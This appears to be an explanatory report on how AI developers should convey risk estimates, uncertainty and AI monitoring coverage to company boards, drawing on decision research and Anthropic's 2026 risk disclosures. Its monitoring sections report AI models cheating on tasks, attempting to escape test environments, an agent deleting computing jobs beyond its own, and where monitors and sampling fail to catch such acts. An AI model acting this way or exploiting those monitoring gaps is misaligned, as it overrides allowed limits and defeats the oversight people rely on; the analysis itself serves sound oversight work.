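Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numerical estimates make decision makers too confident, as opponents of such estimates often argue. They studied two groups of national security officials, 407 people, most of them senior American military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages, with the chances given either in words or in percentages.

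In one group, 199 officials read about the rescue. Support averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale among those who saw words and 4.5 among those who saw percentages, who were also more willing to wait for more information. In the other group, of 208 officials, percentages reduced support for the same version of the raid by a similar amount, but made no significant difference across all the operations combined. Members of the public also became more cautious when they saw numbers.

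Friedman and colleagues don't know why this happened. One possible reason is that probabilities are easier to combine as numbers. It was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could rescue them if they were. Multiplying the two gives the raid a 52% chance of success, which is lower than the words suggest.

Numbers might have the opposite effect on a board considering a very small risk. Readers tend to overestimate the probability behind words such as "very unlikely", so "1 in 5,000" could reassure them. The experiment can't settle this, because most of its probabilities were much larger.

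In a second experiment, officials and members of the public estimated probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The officials were substantially more accurate, but both groups were less accurate when they answered in percentages than in words, because their percentages were more extreme than their knowledge justified. The difference between percentages and words was not significant among the more accurate half of participants. These results matter more for the specialists who write a safety case than for the directors who read it, and suggest that developers should check how accurate their specialists' past estimates have been.

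### Ninety percent sure, and often wrong

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied this overconfidence on a much larger scale. He collected more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO member and partner countries. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

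In surveys, officials could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they were far too sure of their answers. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

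The officials answered 30 to 40 questions quickly, without the research or review that goes into a safety case, so their results don't show that a developer's "1 in 10" always means "1 in 3". Careful professional work can even produce the opposite error. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes's analysis of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. But directors often have to react to a report in a short meeting, and their first impressions may be closer to the officials' quick answers.

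A board also decides as a group. According to research that Friedman reviews, discussion can reduce individual errors when members have different views and information, but it can push members who already think alike towards a more extreme position.

### Politicians, directors and motivated reasoning

Elected politicians also seem to be susceptible to framing. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other citizens, and the framing of a problem strongly affected which risks they would take.

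None of these experiments tested company directors, so applying their results to a board reading a safety case means reasoning by analogy. Directors have legal duties and can question the people who wrote the report, which the doctors and officials could not do. Directors may also have a financial interest in the answer.

That interest could affect how they use their skill with numbers. The experiment on crime and skin rash data described earlier follows *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), in which Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a table of results and asked them to interpret it. When the table was about a skin cream, more numerate people were more often right. When the same numbers were about gun control, numerate people were much more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the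 most.

Later research has not always found this pattern. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. It is uncertain whether numerate people are more prone to this bias than others, but a board shouldn't count on its most numerate member to correct for it.

### What training can fix

Friedman gave some of his officials a short text before the survey. It showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it.

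He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Officials who read the text averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. This was a clear improvement for two minutes' work, but the average official would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

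How people are taught to solve problems about test results greatly affects how well they do. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a computer tutorial that taught some people to put percentages into Bayes' rule and others to turn the percentages into natural frequencies. Five weeks later, the typical person in the first group solved 15% of problems, compared with 90% in the second. In a similar classroom course for medical students, almost three times as many benefited from learning natural frequencies as from learning the rule.

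General training in statistics may help less. De Roo and colleagues found no significant link between how many Bayesian statistics courses legal professionals had taken and how they rated the sound and unsound reports. A company would probably prepare its directors better by having them practise on examples from its own safety case and giving them feedback. The directors might need to repeat the exercise, because Friedman could survey his officials only once and doesn't know how long the benefit of his two-minute text lasts.

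## How should a report show that the estimate itself is uncertain?

A company could tell its board that two risks for the coming year are "low". The first is that a power fault will shut down a data centre for a day. Engineers have years of records from similar buildings, and about 1 in 1,000 has such a fault each year. The second is that a misaligned model will sabotage the company's safety research. Nobody has records of how often this happens, and the company's specialists think the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20.

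The board should treat these risks differently even though they share a label. If the specialists consider each tenfold step in their range equally plausible, the middle of the range is about 1 in 1,400, which looks slightly lower than the data centre's risk. But the average across the range is about 1 in 170, because the few high values outweigh the many low ones. A board that wants to know the expected harm should therefore treat the sabotage as about six times as likely as the power fault.

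Another year of power records would barely change the 1 in 1,000 estimate, but a month of testing might rule out the highest estimates in the sabotage range. So a board could sensibly accept the risk of a power fault today and postpone its decision about sabotage. Anthropic's change of rating in August 2026 was hard to interpret because one word covered both likelihood and confidence.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information might change the estimate. They found that all three affected how national security officials judged high-stakes decisions, and that novices recruited online could tell them apart when making political forecasts.

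Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which the difference mattered. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. "So I can only give this to you with low confidence," he told Bush. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat. If Hayden had said only that a weapons programme was "almost certain", Bush would not have known how little evidence there was.

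### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Developers may fear that readers will trust them less if they admit how unsure they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" for unemployment, or a vague caveat that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All the participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

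| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Adding a range caused a small drop in trust in the number that was not statistically significant, but a vague caveat clearly reduced trust. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range made almost no difference to trust in the source. It is reasonable for readers to trust a number somewhat less when it is uncertain.

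The format also affected trust. In the third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" trusted the figures about as much as people who saw no range. Trust fell when the text gave only the two ends of the range, so a developer should probably print a central estimate with the range. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't recognise it as a sign of uncertainty.

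*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw "range between 10% and 34%". The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no significant effect on trust in its source, while a vague caveat lowered trust in both.

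In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 British people either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. Giving a range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure. The forecast is closer to a safety report, which also has to describe the future.

However, readers may keep their trust because they hardly take in the range. In that British study, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 thought it no more uncertain than did people who saw only the 591. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people noticed a range but did not respond to its width. Participants thought the unemployment figure about equally uncertain whether its range was halved or doubled.

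A director could therefore read "1 in 1,400 (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20)" and remember mainly "1 in 1,400". The top of the widest range in these experiments was only about 13 times its bottom, compared with 5,000 times for the sabotage estimate. A report could explain the width in a sentence, such as "our specialists cannot rule out a chance as high as 1 in 20, which we would consider unacceptable."

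The wider research also suggests that admitting uncertainty does little harm to trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust; 23 of the studies individually showed no effect. They criticise the methods of many of these studies. Most of the studies also used invented communicators, and people may trust a made-up statistics office differently from a company that wants to sell them something.

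Average results can also hide differences between readers. Dries, McDowell and colleagues found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025) that admitting uncertainty reduced trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and increased it among people who did not. On a divided board, a report that admits uncertainty might therefore gain the trust of sceptical directors but lose some trust among those who expected good news.

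A developer also has to consider what happens if its estimate turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a statement from a fictional health authority that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. When the authority later reversed this finding, it lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. AI developers often revise their assessments, so they have a selfish reason as well as an ethical one to be open about uncertainty.

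### Stating confidence on a separate scale

The IPCC asks its authors to rate their confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood. They choose a level from "very low" to "very high", depending on how strong the evidence is and how far scientists agree. For example, they judged with "high confidence" that the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents is "very unlikely" to collapse this century. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) explains these rules and how authors apply them.

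The rules limit when authors may state a likelihood. Authors should give a probability for an event only if their confidence in it is "high" or "very high". If they know only the rough size of something, they should state their confidence where they can and explain the basis for it. If they understand the process poorly, they should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without rating their confidence.

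Under these rules, a climate scientist would probably not call catastrophic misalignment "very unlikely", because the evidence is too weak. The rules would stop developers from attaching a reassuring label to a guess. But a board that still has to decide would have nothing to compare with its limit for acceptable risk.

Even the IPCC's authors have trouble separating its confidence scale from its likelihood scale. Kause and colleagues asked them what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "very unlikely". The authors gave wider ranges when the phrase came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the IPCC assigns each phrase one fixed range. In earlier interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some authors said they considered confidence and likelihood interchangeable. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010,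 despite criticism that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

Medicine has a similar system called GRADE. Reviewers estimate how large a treatment's effect is, then rate how certain they are of that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if, for example, the trials were badly run or their results conflict.

Readers also blend these two judgements. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* reports an experiment in which people read how well eye protection prevents COVID-19, along with a statement about the quality or certainty of the evidence. Those told it was low trusted the information less, thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it than those told it was high.

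A director who reads "1 in 1,000, low confidence" might take the risk less seriously because the evidence is weak. It makes some sense to expect less from a treatment for that reason, but doing the same with a risk could be dangerous, because weak evidence is usually a reason to worry that the true figure is higher. The experiment did not test this, but a report can guard against it by stating which way the estimate could be wrong, with wording such as "we have little evidence, and the risk could be much higher than this."

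A hurried reader could take both halves of "low risk, low confidence" as good news, because the same word describes the good part and the bad part. "Low risk, but weak evidence" is harder to misread.

### How small doubts add up in a safety case

A safety case has many claims, and someone may doubt each of them a little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate how these doubts affect confidence in the whole argument. It uses Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. The method requires developers to check an argument's logic and look for reasons it might be wrong before they put any numbers on it.

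Barrett and colleagues compare the problem to a weather forecast. "It will be sunny tomorrow" is a claim about the weather. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, a reader can have 95% confidence in the next one. That confidence describes the forecaster's reliability, and would still be needed if the forecast itself were a probability.

Barrett and colleagues use a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks as their example. The company claims that if its AI system makes a new type of attack possible, staff will find out and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three steps: detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one more. The example uses seven invented probabilities. Each step has one for the claim given the evidence and another for the trustworthiness of that evidence, and the seventh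 covers whether the three steps together are enough.

| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detect new attacks within one day | 60% | 40% |
| The evidence for this is trustworthy | 80% | 20% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 10% |
| The evidence for this is trustworthy | 90% | 10% |
| Staff shut the system down within one day | 80% | 20% |
| The evidence for this is trustworthy | 70% | 30% |
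| The three steps together are enough | 80% | 20% |

The product method multiplies the seven confidence figures, which gives about 17%. The "sum of doubts" method adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts total 150%, so the result is −50%, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

These results mean that this argument gives little reason to believe the company will stop an attack, not that the company will probably fail. Staff might still stop one even if the argument is flawed. A director who sees "17% confidence" could easily mistake it for an 83% chance of disaster.

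To reach 95% confidence in this one part of the case, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, because 0.993 to the seventh power is 0.952. Adding the doubts gives almost the same requirement, since seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%. If the company had 95% confidence in each component, the product would be only 70%.

A complete safety case has many more components. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the product would fall to about 50%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that specialists could justify 99.3% for even one such claim, since many depend on judgements about the future. They also point out that 95% may be far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

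### Why the result can mislead

The product method assumes that the steps are independent, but the same team and budget may support all three. If the team is good, all three are likely to work. Two claims with 90% confidence each give 81% if they are independent, but 90% if they are always either both true or both false. In the second case, multiplying would make the argument look weaker than it is.

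For backup safeguards, by contrast, assuming that failures are independent can make the risk look too low. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and a company needs only one of them to work, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail. If they share a blind spot, the true figure could be as high as 10%. A board therefore has to know whether a safety case needs every part to work or only one of several before it can tell whether a shared cause would make the true risk higher or lower than the estimate.

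The sum of doubts gives a safe minimum even when the doubts are not independent, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it also assumes independence. However, the minimum quickly falls to zero, and then it is no longer useful.

Both methods also penalise thoroughness, which is a more awkward problem. Every extra claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total, so a company that examines 50 possible weaknesses scores worse than one that examines five. A board that demanded 95% would give its staff a reason to leave out difficult questions. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to raise the score of a careful case by hand, but this brings back the personal judgement that the calculation was supposed to constrain.

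The methods also can't account for the added confidence when a company supports one claim with two different arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. Barrett and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could use independent arguments to build confidence.

The seven starting figures also need a source. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, using language models as the experts. Others can repeat the process and read the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and relying on AI models to judge how far to trust AI models would be especially questionable where the concern is misalignment.

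Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the arithmetic mainly for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In the example, settling a doubt about how quickly staff detect attacks might raise that component from 60% to 85% and the total from 17% to 25%. Settling a doubt about the shutdown procedure would raise the total only to 20%. This comparison helps a developer decide what to work on next, even if nobody believes the 17% figure.

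### What an executive would see

Barrett and colleagues want executives to receive a chart with four ratings: quality of the evidence, quality of the argument, degree of scientific agreement, and numerical confidence. Agreement would count as high only if outsiders with different interests, such as regulators, had reviewed the case thoroughly. In their example chart, numerical confidence is low. They expect that a real safety case would often look like this and that executives would rightly ask why.

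The report could put a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, beside the chart. In it, the evaluator personally declares whether the system meets the claim and whether the evidence is sufficient, and explains which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove their judgement wrong. This makes one person answerable for the judgement, but the judgement could still be wrong. The Dutch legal professionals who rated sound and unsound forensic reports about equally might also have trusted a confident signed statement whether or not it was sound.

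Barrett and colleagues also suggest a probability curve that shows how likely losses of different sizes are. An executive could see from the curve that small losses are common and huge ones rare, which a single figure such as "a 10% risk" can't show. But their own calculations would not produce such a curve, which they leave to future work.

They did not test any of these formats on executives, or report a test on anyone else. They recommend randomised trials with the intended readers, run by people who did not design the visuals. These trials should check whether directors confuse confidence with safety. All four ratings on the chart describe how good the safety case is, not how likely the harm is, so a director might take "low" on the confidence scale to mean low risk.

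### Should developers put a number on misalignment?

Some specialists object to putting any number on the risk of catastrophic misalignment, because no such catastrophe has happened and they have no past cases to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that lacks stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. In these circumstances, a figure such as "0.02%" is an opinion that looks like a measurement. Once it appears in a board paper, people may quote it without its caveats or multiply it by other guesses. A company that needs a figure below some limit may also keep adjusting its assumptions until it gets one.

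Those who want numbers reply that verbal estimates are opinions too, and less transparent ones. Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on the phrase "serious possibility", but the odds they meant by it ranged from 20% to 80%. Defining the words helps only partly because, as Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, attaching a numerical range to a word doesn't remove its imprecision. A company can also adjust the wording to suit itself, which outsiders will find harder to detect than a change to a number.

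Friedman and colleagues observe that critics of precise estimates have rarely tested whether such estimates bias decisions. In their experiments, percentages did not make security officials more eager to act.

Ranges answer much of the complaint about false precision, because readers could hardly mistake "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20" for a measurement. A sceptic could fairly object that specialists tend to make their ranges too narrow and that readers pay little attention to the width. If the risk is known only to within a range that wide, the board needs to be told, even though the range may seem useless to them. Describing the risk as "low" would hide that uncertainty.

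A developer could instead give an upper bound, such as "we are 95% sure that the chance is below 1 in 500 a year". This may be easier to defend than a best estimate, because the developer doesn't have to decide whether the true figure is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million. Test results can partly support the bound, but only if the model behaves in use as it did in testing. The board can compare the bound directly with its own limit.

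The remaining 5% chance that the bound is wrong still matters. If the true risk in that case is 1 in 20, it adds 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, to the overall risk, which is more than the bound itself. A developer that gives an upper bound should therefore also describe how high the risk could be if the bound is wrong.

A report could print separate estimates from five named specialists, including some from outside the company, with a sentence of reasoning from each. The board would see whether the specialists agreed, and the company would find it harder to settle on a convenient figure. But employees might feel pressure to give low estimates under their own names, so the company could collect each estimate separately before any discussion and have an outsider keep the originals.

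*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that sources tend to lose credibility when uncertainty appears as a conflict between experts, compared with when all the experts agree that the matter is uncertain. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that disagreement had a small negative effect, while admitting gaps in knowledge had a small positive effect on credibility. A developer might reasonably dislike losing credibility by reporting disagreement, but a board should trust an estimate less when the specialists disagree.

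The best argument for numbers is that others can check them later. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman could show how overconfident officials were only because they had answered in percentages rather than in phrases like "fairly likely", which he could not have scored.

This argument is weaker for catastrophes, however. Ten years without a disaster would fit an estimate of 1 in 5,000 a year, but would also be about 90% likely if the true risk were 1 in 100 a year. By the time there was enough data to tell which figure was right, the model would be long out of date, and a disaster might already have happened.

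Developers can still check the people who make the estimates by asking them for probabilities on related questions that will be answered within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a monitor by June, or whether the next model will cheat on more than 1% of a set of tasks. Someone who forecasts these results well may still be wrong about a catastrophe. But if events that a specialist calls 5% likely happen a third of the time, the board has good reason to distrust that specialist's estimate of 1 in 5,000.

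## How should monitoring coverage be reported?

A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful activity it examines can still miss almost half of all harmful activity if much of that activity is never examined. Suppose a company's AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month and a monitor examines 60% of them. To test the monitor, staff plant 300 harmful sessions among those it examines, and it flags 270.

The company could report any of three percentages. Monitoring coverage, the share of activity that the monitor examines at all, is 60%. The detection rate, the share of harmful activity that it flags among the harmful activity it examines, is 90%. End-to-end detection, the share of all harmful activity that it flags, is 60% × 90%, or 54%. Of every 100 harmful sessions, the monitor would:

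- flag 54
- examine 6 and miss them
- never examine 40

A director who hears that "our monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions" will probably expect 10 in 100 to get through, but 46 do. "We monitor our models" is even less informative, since it would be true at 1% coverage. The full breakdown also helps a board decide what to pay for. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would flag 60 of the 100 harmful sessions, while the existing monitor with full coverage would flag 90.

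Multiplying coverage by the detection rate gives the end-to-end detection rate only if harm is equally common in examined and unexamined sessions. If nine out of ten harmful sessions fell in the unexamined 40%, end-to-end detection would be 9%. If the company targeted its monitoring well enough to examine 95% of harmful sessions, end-to-end detection would be about 86%.

Low coverage can be reasonable if the unexamined work is harmless. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that running the most capable monitors on everything would be very costly, so developers often use cheap monitors broadly and save stronger ones for riskier activity. Close examination is expensive even on a small scale. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts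 and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000.

### Sixty percent of what?

The company in the example counts sessions, but it could also count users, risky actions or tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Suppose the 600,000 sessions it examines are short chats of 1,000 tokens each, and the 400,000 it doesn't examine are long agent sessions of 50,000 tokens each. It examines 60% of sessions but only about 3% of tokens. If agents can change files and chats can't, it examines none of the actions most likely to cause damage.

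Counting the users covered by monitoring could show whether any employees work entirely outside it, and counting tokens gives some idea of how much material the monitor processes. For residual risk, it is usually most useful to count risky actions, such as changing the code that trains a model or opening a store of sensitive data. The company's definition of "risky" belongs beside the percentage, because a narrow definition would make its coverage look better.

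### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic describes its monitoring of internal use in an appendix to the August risk report. It uses two monitors, both of them Claude models, which review activity after it has happened. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists how much of each kind of traffic they examine:

| Activity | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
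| Outputs with extended thinking, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Extended thinking is reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A tool call is a command the model sends to another program, for example to run code or delete a file.

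Anthropic could truthfully say that it examines all of some agent traffic, or one item in 5,000 of other traffic. Even a claim of full coverage needs explaining, because the monitor behind it checks only what the model produced, not what it was given. A command that looks harmless might alarm someone who could see the request that led to it.

Monitors catch much more bad behaviour when they can read an agent's reasoning. In METR research cited by Charnock and colleagues, monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the reasoning and 80% with it. At 60% coverage, end-to-end detection would be 31% without access and 48% with it. This advantage may shrink with newer models. OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, so a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

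Anthropic's figures also show how much the choice of unit matters. The second monitor samples 25% of consequential tool calls, yet about half of the tokens from agent software reach it, probably because an agent's input usually includes the earlier part of its session. If each call has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 94% chance of examining at least one call in a session with ten consequential calls. A board paper could therefore report the same arrangement as 25%, 50% or 94% coverage.

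All these figures were soon out of date. The report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. That is an improvement, but a reader can't tell whether "most" means 55% or 99%, or how large a sample the monitors take. A coverage figure needs a date, and a company that announces an increase should give the new figure.

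Few other companies publish anything comparable. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published information about this kind of monitoring. thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot in its risk report that it did not have to. A company that published only "we monitor our models" would have given critics much less to evaluate.

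### An average can hide the weakest area

The 60% in the example is an average, and the company might reach it like this:

| Kind of work | Sessions a month | Share examined | Flagged, of every 1,000 harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 500,000 | 100% | 900 |
| Analysing data | 400,000 | 25% | 225 |
| Tests of hacking skill | 100,000 | 0.2% | About 2 |
| All work | 1,000,000 | 60% | 540 |

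The last column assumes that the monitor's 90% detection rate holds everywhere. The bottom row also assumes that harm is equally common in all three kinds of work, but a model is more likely to attack a computer system during the hacking tests, where its task is to practise such attacks. If all of the month's harmful sessions occur in those tests, the monitor will flag about 2 in 1,000 of them, while a board that sees only the bottom row will expect it to flag 540 in 1,000.

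The company could also raise its average coverage without making anyone much safer. Examining another 100,000 data sessions would raise overall coverage from 60% to 70% but leave coverage of the hacking tests at 0.2%. GovAI recommends that companies report the share they monitor for each type of deployment, which would show that the hacking tests were still almost entirely unmonitored.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. That figure is plausible, but Anthropic's own account supports only part of this claim. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.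 It gives no percentage. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside partner's test environment, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing, so a table of Anthropic's internal traffic may not describe them well.

The exact figure matters less than it might seem. A random 0.2% sample of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched would contain almost a million transcripts, but if each of the four incidents filled one transcript, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of including any incident. Even a 10% sample would have only about a one in three chance.

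OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI still missed the Hugging Face incident, which arose in activity that the relevant monitors did not cover. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements.

Sampling is useful for estimating how common a problem is. If an error-free monitor examined 20,000 random sessions out of 10 million and found nothing harmful, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 6,700 sessions were harmful. But there could still be almost 1,500 harmful sessions among the 10 million. A board should know whether the company is sampling an area to measure a problem or to catch it.

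It also matters whether the company keeps records of the sessions it doesn't examine. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of old transcripts only because it had kept them. In another case it disclosed, an AI agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. "Not examined" can therefore mean either that staff can still check the session later or that they have no record to check.

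### How much can a test of the monitor prove?

The 90% detection rate in the example comes from 300 planted sessions, and another 300 would probably give a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for this chance variation, is about 86% to 93%. With 60% coverage, end-to-end detection is between about 52% and 56%.

A perfect score needs the same caution. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful sessions would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all 300 planted sessions (0.99 to the power of 300). Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, after *n* independent tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*, which is 1% for 300 tests. To support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful sessions, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

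A report can fairly say "No misses in 300 tests, so the miss rate is probably below 1%", but not "our monitor catches everything". The 1% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If staff wrote ten kinds of attack and made 30 near-identical copies of each, they would learn little more than they would from ten tests. After ten tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 26%.

Neither calculation allows for the chance that planted attacks are easier to spot than real ones. Charnock and colleagues describe a test in which a monitor that Anthropic uses during training reliably caught around 90% of known ways of cheating on tasks. In a harsher version, around 40% of the cheats fell below the monitor's severity threshold. Anthropic considers that version unrealistically hard, and the detection rate for real attempts could lie between the two results or outside them.

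If the true detection rate in the example were 50%, end-to-end detection would be 30%, far below the interval of 52% to 56%. A director could easily mistake that narrow interval for evidence that the company understands its monitor well, but it accounts only for chance variation in a test of 300 sessions. GovAI recommends that companies make their planted attacks resemble the ones they fear, because the measured detection rates are informative only if the attacks are realistic in this way. A board could ask who designed the attacks and whether anyone outside the monitoring team tried to make them harder.

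OpenAI instead reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI notes that this is weak evidence of coverage if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

A company also has to say which part of its system it tested. Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it in April, to clarify that attempts to defeat the monitoring had targeted one key component and not the full system. Few readers would have noticed the difference, but a successful test of one stage doesn't show what happens to an alarm afterwards.

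### What happens after an alarm?

Suppose that 10 of the company's million sessions in a month are harmful. The monitor examines about six of them and flags 5.4 on average. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless sessions it examines, which comes to 600 false alarms. Because harmful sessions are so rare, only 5.4 of about 605 alarms are real, or 1 in 112. Most positive results in the breast cancer problem were wrong for the same reason.

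The monitor can still be a good one, because its share of false alarms depends partly on how many sessions are harmful. If 1,000 sessions were harmful, about 540 of the same monitor's roughly 1,140 alarms would be real. But staff have to find the few real alarms among about 140 a week. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand, after an automated filter has removed likely false alarms. If the company in the example also reviewed only 50 alarms a week, chosen at random, reviewers would see about a third of all alarms, and the share of harmful sessions that reached a person would fall from 54% to 19%. A good filter would do much better than random choice, but it can also throw out real cases.

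Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks but, according to GovAI, not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review that follow a flag. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. When Anthropic checked the environments it trains its models in, it found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

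With further invented figures, the fate of 100 harmful sessions might look like this:

| Stage | Harmful sessions remaining |
|---|---|
| The session takes place | 100 |
| The monitor examines it | 60 |
| The monitor flags it | 54 |
| The filter passes it to a reviewer | 45 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 40 |
| Staff act in time to prevent damage | 30 |

The board needs the bottom row most, since it wants to know how often monitoring prevents damage. The company could still put "90% detection" in its board paper, because 54 is 90% of 60.

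That row depends heavily on speed. Offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after it takes them, can't prevent an agent from deleting a file, but it may let staff restore the file and stop the agent from deleting more. GovAI therefore wants companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection. An average delay could mislead here too, because a monitor that finds most attacks in an hour and the rest after three months would look better than it is.

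After the July incidents, Anthropic built a real-time classifier for its own tests. When a model tries aggressively to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A company that uses both real-time blocking and later review should report their coverage separately, because blocking an attack leaves a very different amount of risk from discovering it a week later.

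### Will repeated misbehaviour be caught?

Anthropic argues that staff would detect at least one of a model's attempts to cause serious harm. This argument can be strong even when a monitor misses many of those attempts.

If coverage is *c*, the detection rate is *d* and a model makes *n* independent attempts, each attempt has a chance of *c* × *d* of raising an alarm. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *c* × *d*) to the power of *n*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

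1 − (1 − *c* × *d*)ⁿ

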